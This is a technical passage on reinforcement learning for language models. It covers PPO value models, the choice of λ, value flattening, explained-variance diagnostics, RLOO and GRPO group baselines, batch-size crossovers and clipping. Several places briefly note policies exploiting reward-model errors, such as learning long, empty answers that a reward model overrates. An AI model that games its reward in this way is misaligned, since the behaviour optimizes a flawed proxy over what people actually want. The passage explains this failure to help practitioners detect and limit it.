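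*S3AC* (2026) reports that, for a 35-billion-parameter model, pretraining on responses from several policies gave better early predictions and a better final policy, although the datasets also differed in size. It also reports that the value model's new output layer, with 2,048 parameters, accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm in the first ten updates. Gradient clipping scales down the whole gradient when its norm is too large, so a large gradient in this layer can leave the rest of the network with almost no update.

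With a learned reward model, developers have used shorter warm-ups. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes PPO runs on preference data that updated only the value model for the first 30 steps. Similarly, in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a value model copied from an ordinary reward model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate. That paper also trains a reward model whose scores for partial responses can serve as value predictions from the first step. Using one frozen copy as both the reward model and the value model cut peak GPU memory by 27%, time per step by 19% and KL divergence by 26%. The reward model's scores on validation data stayed about the same, but those scores don't measure whether people would like the responses as much.

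*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model directly on the preference data and keeps it frozen throughout the run, with no separate reward model. This method matched or beat other RLHF methods on three chat benchmarks. The argument is that PPO collects no new human judgements, so training the value model during the run adds no information beyond the original comparisons. But the value of a partial response also depends on the policy that will finish it, so a frozen model's estimates can become outdated as the policy changes, which is a reason for caution in long runs.

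### The training target and the choice of λ

In standard PPO, λ also affects what the value model learns, because the value model's target is the advantage plus its old prediction, A_t + V(s_t). For the first token of the example, the target is 1 at λ = 1 and 0.88 at λ = 0.9. When λ is below 1, the value model learns partly from its own earlier predictions, and near the start of a long response it learns almost entirely from them.

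Yuan and colleagues therefore use two settings. The value model gets λ = 1, so its target is simply the final reward, while the policy's advantages keep a lower λ. Together with pretraining, this raised PPO's AIME score from 5.6% to 41.9%. Their comparison of settings for the policy, with the value model always at λ = 1, favours values slightly below 1:

| λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
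| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

They also argue that the separate settings add no bias to the policy gradient, whatever the value model predicts. This is true when the predictions are used as a baseline, but not when they are used for bootstrapping. The table suggests that the reduction in noise was worth some bias in these runs.

A single λ can't suit responses of very different lengths. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, calculate it for each response from the length L:

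λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), which here equals αL. Each advantage therefore covers roughly a fixed fraction α of the response before relying on predictions. With their α of 0.05, λ is 0.99 for 2,000 tokens and 0.999 for 20,000. Later work uses much longer horizons. Qi and colleagues use α = 0.4, and Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tried a fixed λ of 0.999888 in *Le Critique*. The following table gives the final error's weight in the advantage at the start of a response under each rule, rounded to the nearest percent.

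| λ | 48 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 − 1/(0.05L) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 − 1/(0.4L) | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.999888 | 99% | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The third row is surprising because Yue and colleagues introduced the rule to help with long responses. The rule lengthens the look-ahead, but the final reward still has a direct weight of only about 2 in a billion at the start of a response. Information about the outcome reaches early tokens through the value model, which trains on the full reward. This may be why the method depends so heavily on a good value model. The full version scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 45 with a fixed λ, 33 without separate settings for the two models and 11 without value pretraining. Four other changes, to clipping, the loss and sampling, each added 5 to 14 points.

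For a 48-token summary, α = 0.05 gives a λ of only 0.58, so the rule needs a larger α for short responses. Small differences in λ near 1 can also matter. Venkatraman and colleagues got clearly higher rewards on automatically checked puzzles with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. They point out that earlier comparisons, including DeepSeek's for R1, often tested 0.95 against 1 and could easily have missed the best setting.

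### Output range and advantage normalization

Yue and colleagues removed parts of a finished method one by one, whereas Qi and colleagues repaired a standard recipe step by step. Qi and colleagues chose 1,460 mathematical problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, and trained the model on them for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses each. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on a set this small and easy, so a lower score can't be blamed on the problems. They used AIME 2025 to check whether the policy was improving or just memorizing.

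1. Ordinary PPO with λ = 1 improved and then collapsed. Changing the clipping rule to limit the absolute change in a token's probability (a method called DPPO) made training stable. Lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again. Qi and colleagues kept this setting for the next steps because it exposes errors in the value model.
2. The value model was predicting values below 0 and above 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. Restricting its output to that range stabilized training, and the reward approached 1.
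3. Training the value model on the final reward, as in VC-PPO, made learning faster and steadier than a target with λ = 0.99.
4. Leaving the advantages unnormalized gave about the same training reward and reduced overfitting on AIME.
5. Giving the value model the reference answer sped up learning, but the AIME score peaked earlier and then declined.
6. Without the reference answer, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training set fastest but AIME accuracy fell after its initial peak. With λ = 1 there was no such decline, but learning was slower. The length-adaptive rule with α = 0.4 gave the best balance.

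To restrict the range in the second step, they pass the raw output z through an arctangent:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) × (½ + arctan(z)/π)

The normalization in the fourth step is a default in many PPO programs, which subtract the batch mean from every advantage and divide by the standard deviation. This keeps the size of the updates constant, even when they should shrink. Suppose the policy has learned nearly everything it can, and the remaining advantages, mostly errors in the value model, have a standard deviation of 0.01. After division, an advantage of 0.02 becomes 2, as large as a strong signal early in training. Subtracting the mean can also reverse an advantage's sign. If the batch mean is 0.3, a token's advantage of 0.1 becomes -0.2, and the update makes that token less likely.

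Qi and colleagues then used 40,300 problems. Restricting the range still clearly helped, but dropping normalization made only a modest difference. With a 30-billion-parameter model, a baseline with separate λ settings and the length-adaptive rule, but without these two changes, stopped improving on AIME within the first 100 steps.

Neither change carries over directly to a learned reward model. Its scores have no fixed range, so a developer would have to clip or rescale them before restricting the predictions. The spread of scores also differs between reward models, which is a practical reason for some form of normalization. *Probing Preference Representations* standardized the rewards themselves in its preference runs, using the mean and variance of the last 1,000 scores. The closest evidence from Qi and colleagues is their test with rubric-graded responses. Both changes helped there, but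 the reward range was known in advance.

### Value flattening

Even with a sound target, a value model can miss the differences between tokens that it is mainly meant to capture. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) cut each response to a mathematical problem at 19 points, had the policy finish each partial response 128 to 256 times, and used the success rate as an estimate of the true value. The success rate often jumped between neighbouring points, while the value model's predictions hardly changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this *value flattening*. If V is flat, every δ before the last token is close to 0 and all the tokens in a response get nearly the same advantage. The value model then gives PPO little more information than a single score per response would.

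They trace part of the problem to the loss. When the only reward comes at the end and λ = 1, every position in a response has the same target R. For a response of T tokens with predictions v_t and mean prediction v̄, the squared error splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (v_t − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (v_t − v̄)²

The first part of the loss measures how far the average prediction is from the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so differences between predictions add to the loss. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.3 halfway through a response and 0.9 near the end, and the response succeeds. Correct predictions at those two points have a loss of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, while predicting 0.6 at both has a loss of 0.16.

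Flat predictions still aren't optimal in principle. If the policy continued from the halfway point many times and 70% of the continuations failed, 0.3 would be the better prediction. But in training, the policy usually continues a partial response only once, so the value model has to infer the 0.3 from other responses. Li and colleagues identify the similarity of neighbouring positions as a second cause. Two partial responses that differ by one token produce nearly the same gradient, so thousands of positions mostly repeat the same update.

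To fix this, they train the value model at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, with a fourth at 95% for responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The model still makes predictions at every token. Training at these positions reduced its squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the first three. Average accuracy on seven mathematical benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

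Training on up to eight positions worked well, but using 16 or 64 brought back most of the problem. Three random positions scored 36.6%, slightly worse than training on every token, even though they restrict the variance penalty just as much. Using fewer positions is therefore not enough, and consistent coverage of the response also seems to matter. Removing the extra position near the end raised the rate of repetitive output from 1.1% to 18.3%. Li and colleagues tested only verifiable rewards and used no KL penalty. In RLHF, this penalty makes the targets differ slightly along a response, so the decomposition applies only approximately.

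### Giving the value model more information or time to reason

PPO discards the value model after training, so it can receive information that the policy must not have. A reference answer makes the value model's task easier, because the model can compare a partial solution with the correct result instead of solving the problem itself. With λ = 1, the extra information leaves the policy gradient unbiased as long as it doesn't depend on the token the policy is choosing. Venkatraman and colleagues explain that a reference answer or other responses to the same prompt meet this condition, but the response's own later text and reward do not.

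In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the better-informed value model led to higher rewards than an ordinary one in all four settings. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the value model received the solved grid. In a programming task, it received three other responses and their rewards, and it beat a group baseline that the ordinary value model had not beaten. Both kinds of value model needed two machines with eight H200 GPUs each, in addition to the two to four machines that a run with a group baseline used. The researchers matched the number of responses in these comparisons but not the amount of computation.

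Showing the value model examples of success and failure may help more than showing it the reference answer alone. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the value model one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem, both labelled. A 4-billion-parameter policy then averaged 50.3% accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks, against 43.5% with ordinary PPO, 45.6% with only the reference answer and 44.1% with unlabelled examples. With the labelled examples, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached 49.9% using a value model of 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 47.9% for ordinary PPO with a full-sized value model. By the 16-byte rule, the smaller value model needs 27 GB of memory instead of 128 GB, although it has to process two more responses for each one it evaluates.

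Preference tasks usually have no reference answer to give the value model. If the policy generates several responses per prompt, the value model could instead take the other responses and their reward-model scores as input, but these experiments didn't test that. Such input might not improve the policy even if it improves the value model's predictions, as Qi and colleagues found when they gave the value model the rubric.

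The text-reasoning value model of Shan and colleagues gives a score from 0 to 10. They also trained ordinary value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and results varied widely between random seeds. They use complexity theory to explain this, arguing that a single pass through a fixed number of layers can perform only a limited amount of step-by-step computation, and that predicting success can require more. The reasoning version also receives the policy's size and recent average reward, since the chance of success depends on which policy is solving the problem. Even GPT-5 predicted poorly without training on this policy's results, with a squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter value model.

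The reasoning value model picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary value model and 12.5% for guessing. The effect on the policy was smaller, with average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks of 51.9%, against 50.4% for VC-PPO. Each iteration took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. For most runs, changing an ordinary value model's training positions or the information it is given looks like a less compute-intensive first step. The gains from those changes also suggest that a lack of computation is only part of the problem.

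### Signs of a bad value model in the logs

The usual measure of a value model is its *explained variance*:

EV = 1 − Var(target − prediction) / Var(target)

A perfect value model has an explained variance (EV) of 1, and one with an EV of 0 is no better than a constant. *EVPO* (2026) proves that once EV falls below 0, the value model makes advantages noisier than a simple batch average would. Its method switches to the batch average whenever EV is negative, and it did better than always using either baseline on four planning, agent and mathematics tasks. A positive EV may still be too low for assigning credit within a response. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), crediting separate segments of a tool-using response helped only once EV reached about 0.60, because each segment's credit is the difference between two predictions and is sensitive to errors in both.

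A high EV is weaker evidence than a low one. In the third step of the test by Qi and colleagues, EV quickly rose to almost 1 while training remained unstable. The target used λ = 0.99 and so consisted largely of the value model's own predictions, which were easy to match. EV is only meaningful when measured against the observed reward. It also does not detect constant errors, since subtracting 0.3 from every prediction leaves both variances unchanged. The value loss does show such an error, so plotting the two together is useful.

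A value model can also get a high EV by separating easy prompts from hard ones while its predictions stay flat within each response. Li and colleagues found that ordinary PPO's value model got better at distinguishing successful responses from failures during training, even as its predictions varied less within each response. More favourably for EV, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across nine checkpoints between EV and the value model's ability to rank successful attempts at a problem above failed ones. This is good evidence about whole attempts, but it doesn't show whether the value model can find the step where an attempt went wrong.

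An accurate value model does not guarantee that the policy is improving. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), explained variance (EV) was above 0.95 late in runs whose reward had already collapsed, perhaps because a policy that fails the same way every time is easy to predict. *EasyPPO* (2026) found a positive EV while one PPO variant was getting worse at a search task, and recommends reading EV and the value model's gradient norm alongside task scores.

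Other warning signs are easier to interpret. If average advantages are much higher at the start of responses than at the end, and responses are getting shorter, the value model probably still has the bias of the reward model it came from. Predictions outside the possible range of rewards suggest that the model's output has no limit. In a healthy pretraining run from *Unlocking the Critic*, the average prediction moved from −5.5 to the average reward within about 20 steps, and the gradient norm fell by a factor of about a thousand.

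The most direct way to check a value model is to sample new continuations from partial responses and compare their average reward with the model's prediction, as Li and colleagues did. This also works with a learned reward model if its scores replace success rates. Their full check needs more than 150,000 continuations, but a rough one is practical. Cutting 20 responses at three points each and sampling 32 continuations from each point takes 1,920 continuations, fewer than two batches of 1,024 responses.

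## Choosing between a value model and several samples per prompt

The policy can answer the same prompt several times, and the average of the rewards estimates the expected reward at the start of a response. This *group baseline* is simpler than training a value model and would free 112 GB in the earlier memory example, but it gives one estimate per prompt, whereas a value model gives one per token.

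### Two formulas and one group of rewards

Suppose the policy generates G responses to a prompt, with rewards R_1 to R_G. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others. (REINFORCE is the usual name for the plain policy gradient.)

A_i = R_i − (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

The policy samples the other responses independently of response i, so their average reward can't depend on the tokens in response i. Subtracting that average as a baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

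GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Including the response in its own average does little harm because it only multiplies each RLOO advantage in the group by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses per prompt. Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. The Dr. GRPO variant omits this division.

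In this invented example, the rewards for four summaries of the beach post have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The first summary has a reward of 1.5, as in the earlier example.

| Summary | Reward | Reward minus mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.13 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

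*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, so the samples in a group are compared only on their reward model scores. The penalty separately raises the probability of a sampled token if the reference model assigns it a higher probability than the policy does, and lowers it otherwise.

### Shared credit and tied groups

Every token in summary 1 gets the same advantage, including any that made the summary worse. With enough samples, a wrong detail that lowers the score will appear more often in below-average summaries, so the updates will make it less likely on average. But each update is noisier than it would be with accurate credit for each token, and the noise tends to grow with the length of the summary. For a single final reward between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the plain policy gradient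 that rises in proportion to the number of steps.

In long responses, many of those tokens have little effect on the outcome. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model finish partial solutions 32 times each, and the success rate often settled well before the end. Their method trains on each response only up to a random cutoff. It gives more weight to positions that the cutoff often removes, so the average update is the same as with full responses. They report large savings in training compute and memory at similar accuracy, both on RLHF benchmarks and in mathematics. But all the tokens before the cutoff still share one advantage.

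When all responses in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. With pass-or-fail rewards, a success rate of p and G responses per group, the expected share of such groups is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%, so most rollouts are wasted when the success rate is very high. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such runs, recommends logging this share from the first step.

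A prompt also gives GRPO no signal when all its responses fail equally. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the model learned nothing from GRPO training on 30 safety prompts and started learning only with 1,000. Prompts whose responses were all equally unsafe are the likely reason, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

Learned reward models rarely give two different responses exactly the same score, so near-ties are a bigger concern than exact ties. If the four summaries had scored 1.005, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.997, their RLOO advantages would be a hundred times smaller than in the table. Their GRPO advantages would be unchanged, even though differences that small are probably errors in the reward model.

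GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, which can inflate small reward differences. With pass-or-fail rewards and groups of up to 16, the standard deviation of a group with both passes and failures is at least 0.24, so the division can't inflate anything very much. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. In one simulated control task, Wei and colleagues found that the standard deviation at the 95th percentile of groups was 22 times that at the 5th percentile early in training and 657 times later on. Dividing by it made GRPO worse on that task but made almost no difference in their other five control settings. A learned reward model gives continuous rewards, so RLOO or Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the standard deviation, looks like the safer default.

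### The case against value models

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that PPO was built to limit large, noisy updates, which are rarely a problem in RLHF. In traditional reinforcement learning, a policy starts out acting at random, and such updates can ruin it. A language model that has been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients should be much less noisy than the size of its vocabulary suggests. In their view, it therefore isn't worth accepting bias to reduce the noise further. They also point out that the reward model scores only complete responses, so they think it makes more sense to treat the whole response as one action than to estimate the value of every partial response.

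They tested this with learned reward models, using Llama and Pythia models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama on the dialogues with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, and clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss on average. The policy gradient without bootstrapping beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. RLOO beat PPO, DPO and a method that trains only on the best of several sampled responses, in every combination of model and dataset they tried.

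The λ experiment is stronger evidence against bootstrapping from a value model trained by the methods of the time than against having a value model. PPO still has a value model at λ = 1, so the best run in that comparison used one. The RLOO results are more direct evidence because RLOO has no value model. They also come from learned rewards, which almost none of the more recent comparisons use. But the tasks have short responses, where sharing one advantage among all the tokens does the least harm.

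### Better values from extra samples

If token-level credit were unnecessary, improving it shouldn't help. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested this in mathematics by replacing the value model with extra samples. It splits each solution into reasoning steps. At each step, the policy completes the partial solution nine times, and the average reward is the value estimate. If three of nine continuations succeed before a step and seven of nine after it, every token in that step has an advantage of 7/9 − 3/9 ≈ 0.44. The policy trains only on the original response, not on the continuations.

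The VinePPO paper compares its method with a carefully tuned PPO on models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, keeping all other settings the same. VinePPO's training steps took up to five times as long as PPO's for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. It still reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one, because it needed 9 and 2.8 times fewer steps, respectively. It also beat RLOO and GRPO on both mathematical datasets.

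The VinePPO paper tested PPO's value model by estimating the true value at each step from 256 continuations. The value model's predictions came within 0.05 of this estimate at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, the value model did little better than chance for most of training. Yet its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally be considered healthy. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps are more alike across solutions and easier to memorize, while VinePPO's errors shrank.

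Accurate credit within a response helped a lot in these runs, and an ordinary value model didn't provide it. This is consistent with the preference results, since an estimator can be worse than none if it adds bias, and credit is harder to estimate in multi-step mathematics than in a short summary. The experiments predate most of the repairs to value models described in the previous section, and the reward was always the correctness of the final answer. With a learned reward, the reward model would also have to score every continuation.

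### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Both a value model and a larger batch reduce the noise in the gradient, so the benefit of one should depend on the other. Earlier comparisons mostly used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across the more than 1,200 training runs described above, all of which used automatic rewards and 96 of which used language models.

The experiments covered three kinds of task: two simulated control problems, single-turn mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, and terminal tasks in which a 4-billion-parameter agent runs commands for up to 64 turns. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective and the same number of responses per update. PPO used one response per prompt and GRPO usually 16, so an update on 128 responses covered 128 prompts with PPO and only 8 with GRPO. Covering fewer prompts could put GRPO at a disadvantage, but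 in a separate check of gradient quality in mathematics and control, groups of 16 were close to the best size.

PPO set λ by the length-adaptive rule, with α = 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the start of a long response, these settings give the observed reward a direct weight of about 0%, 14% and 51%. The table shows average test scores, in percent.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
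|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
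| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, PPO leads GRPO by up to 2.7 points at the smallest batch, but the lead disappears by 1,024 responses. From that point on, the PPO version that relies most on the value model stays behind GRPO, while the other two end level with GRPO. For terminal agents, PPO's lead is larger, up to 5.9 points, and disappears only at 2,048 responses. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point or two there means little.

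Longer tasks favoured PPO in the control experiments too. When the task was to control a simulated pendulum for 5 steps, GRPO beat PPO with α = 0.1 even when GRPO made only 4 attempts per update. To beat it at 25 steps, GRPO needed 256 attempts per update, and at 200 steps it needed 65,536. On a harder task, controlling a running robot, PPO with α = 0.5 or 1.5 was still ahead at 200 steps with the largest batch.

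Which method uses less GPU time depends on the number of responses per update. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512 and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The 91 hours leave out about 50 for pretraining the value model, which Wei and colleagues did once for all their PPO runs. A team training only one policy with PPO would therefore need about 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 responses per update, the two methods scored the same and GRPO took 18–29% less GPU time. None of these figures include the processors that run the agents' commands, which would add more for larger batches.

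### Calculating the crossover

Wei and colleagues explain the pattern by how well a batch's gradient lines up with the true policy gradient. Their model has two quantities for each method. The alignment c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so c = 1 means no error in direction however large the batch. The noise scale ν is the variance contributed by a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B responses,

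expected alignment ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The formula holds because noise lengthens the batch gradient by a factor of about √(1 + ν/B) but on average adds nothing in the right direction. This divides the cosine by the same factor. As B grows, the noise term vanishes and the cosine approaches c.

Bootstrapping lowers ν but also lowers c if the value model is wrong. A group baseline without the division by the standard deviation has c = 1 and a higher ν. Take c = 0.8 and ν = 500 for PPO, and c = 1 and ν = 2,000 for GRPO (illustrative values):

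| Responses per update | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 2,048 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 8,192 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for B gives the crossover:

B* = (c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO) / (c_GRPO² − c_PPO²)

= (0.64 × 2,000 − 1 × 500) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 2,170

The crossover B* is very sensitive to PPO's alignment c. Lighter bootstrapping might raise c to 0.95 and PPO's noise scale to 1,000, which would put B* at about 8,260. If a longer task doubled both noise scales, B* would also double.

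In the control tasks, Wei and colleagues compared these predictions with a nearly exact gradient computed from about two million attempts. The median error was 0.003 for the running robot and 0.015 for the pendulum. GRPO's noise scale for the robot rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task lengthened from 5 to 200 steps. Wei and colleagues did not measure c and ν for both methods in the language-model runs, where the Adam optimizer and slightly outdated samples also weaken the link between the gradient's direction and progress. The formula is a good guide to which way the crossover moves, but a team can't know its own B* in advance.

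### A rule for choosing

The relevant batch size is the number of responses per update (64 for InstructGPT), which can be much smaller than the number the policy generates at once.

1. If the GPUs can't hold another trained model, even a smaller one or one with adapters, use a group baseline.
2. For responses of up to a few hundred tokens scored by a learned reward model, start with RLOO. The direct evidence favours it, and there is little to gain from separate credit for each token.
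3. For long reasoning or agent tasks, use a value model with light bootstrapping below about 500 responses per update. Use a group baseline above about 1,000 for single-turn tasks and 2,000 for agents. In between, try both.
4. If each rollout is expensive, because it takes minutes or needs paid tools, move those thresholds up.

The thresholds are rough because they come from two small models, each with one set of tasks. The developers of GLM-5.2 also chose a value model for long agent tasks, which fits the third rule.

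The fourth rule depends on what share of rollouts the value model has to save to break even. In the terminal experiments, that share was 18–29%. In the earlier cost example, it would be about 35% if the GPU generates a hundred responses at a time and about 22% if it generates ten, because generation is then slower and each response takes more GPU time.

The noise calculation also applies to learned rewards, because it doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. The batch sizes at which GRPO caught up with PPO will probably be different. GRPO should catch up at smaller batch sizes on preference tasks, because responses are usually much shorter than an agent's 64 turns and graded scores produce fewer tied groups. The value models in these experiments had access to reference solutions or hidden tests, which preference tasks rarely have. This access made little difference in mathematics, where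 a value model without it came within 0.9 points at every batch size tested. Wei and colleagues did not repeat that check for terminal agents, where PPO's advantage was largest.

A comparison on preference data also needs a measure other than reward. Higher reward usually means a method has learned the task better if the reward is verifiable, but with a learned reward it may only mean the method began exploiting the reward model's errors sooner. A trial of RLOO against PPO should therefore give both the same GPU-hours and have people, or a judge not used in training, compare the resulting responses.

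## Limiting the size of each policy update

A value model and a group baseline both supply advantages, but neither determines how far the policy should move. An update that is too small wastes rollouts that took a lot of compute to generate, while one that is too large can make the policy write worse responses, which then become the data for the next update.

Researchers often call PPO stable because it limits this movement, but the word needs a definition that a developer can check. A run is stable if:

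- its reward doesn't rise and then collapse
- its KL divergence and gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) don't jump
- runs that differ only in their random seed end with similar results
- moderate changes to the settings don't ruin it.

A run can meet all four conditions and still produce a bad model. If the reward model overrates long, empty answers, the policy will steadily learn to write them, even in a stable run. Smaller updates slow this overoptimization but don't prevent it.

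### What clipping does to one token

With ε = 0.2, the effect of clipping depends on the sign of a token's advantage and on the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Gradient raises the probability | Gradient raises the probability | No gradient |
| Negative | No gradient | Gradient lowers the probability | Gradient lowers the probability |

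For a token with an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3, the two products in the objective are 1.3 and 1.2. The smaller, 1.2, is a constant, so there is no gradient. At a ratio of 0.7, the products are 0.7 and 0.8. The smaller one now depends on the policy, so the gradient can raise the token's probability again. A good token's ratio can fall this low because all tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one changes others. Without the minimum, this correction would disappear. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested a version without the minimum on control tasks in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, and it performed extremely badly.

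Clipping removes the gradient that would push a token's probability ratio further past the limit, but it doesn't stop the ratio from moving. Gradients from other tokens and the optimizer's momentum can push it outwards, and *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped token then has no gradient of its own to pull it back. Wang and colleagues saw ratios above 4 on almost all of their control tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2.

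The ratio also reflects only the change in the sampled token's probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy samples the first. An update could leave the first at 0.5, raise the second to almost 0.5 and lower the third to almost 0, and the ratio would still be 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the old and new policies has no upper bound even when the sampled token's ratio stays within the limits.

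### Several updates from one batch

On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. A run that makes only one update per batch therefore follows the ordinary policy gradient, and the size of each step depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and any cap on the gradient norm.

Clipping matters when a run makes several updates per batch. The number of updates equals the passes over the batch (epochs) times the minibatches in each pass. InstructGPT used a single pass with eight minibatches, which gave eight updates, each from 64 new responses. Four passes over a whole batch of 512 give four updates, each less noisy, but all four repeat the same sampling error. Both approaches get more learning from each rollout because the extra updates need no new generation. However, the later updates use responses the policy generated before the earlier updates changed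 it.

Suppose each update raises the log-probability of a token by 0.05. After three updates its ratio is 1.16, which is still below the clipping limit, so the fourth update has a gradient. That update takes the ratio to 1.22, past the limit, before clipping takes effect. The next batch comes from the new policy, so the ratio starts again at 1. After ten such batches the token is more than seven times as likely as at the start. The KL penalty limits this gradual drift across batches, which clipping does not prevent.

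Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task. With clipping, the average was 0.76 for ε = 0.1, 0.82 for ε = 0.2 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74. These results explain why 0.2 became the default, but they come from networks with two layers of 64 units, which are far smaller than language models.

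### Early experience with language models

PPO has a reputation for fragility in RLHF largely because OpenAI's results were difficult to reproduce. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter chat models and found that standard PPO fell into fixed patterns of response. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses better. More informative signs were rising KL divergence, longer responses and falling perplexity, which means that the policy was giving its own tokens ever higher probabilities.

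Zheng and colleagues' stable recipe, PPO-max, standardizes and clips the rewards, pretrains the value model, caps the gradient norm, adds some ordinary language-model training and includes a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. They found this penalty critical for long runs, although Anthropic had earlier seen little effect from a coefficient of 0.001. Limiting rewards or advantages alone only delayed collapse, whereas the whole recipe trained for 10,000 steps without it. Annotators comparing responses to harmful prompts preferred the English model's answers in 62% of cases and the supervised model's in 5%.

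Much of this failure came from the policy reliably producing responses that the reward model overrated, which is not unstable optimization by the definition above. The most important remedy was to keep the policy close to its starting point.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's summarization work with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. They used one learning rate throughout, with no search for the best value. The largest policy, with 6.9 billion parameters, produced summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO is therefore not always as delicate as its reputation suggests, provided that the implementation is right. Several details affect whether the training signal makes sense at all:

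- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, must be off. Otherwise the same policy gives a token a different probability each time, and the ratios don't start at 1.
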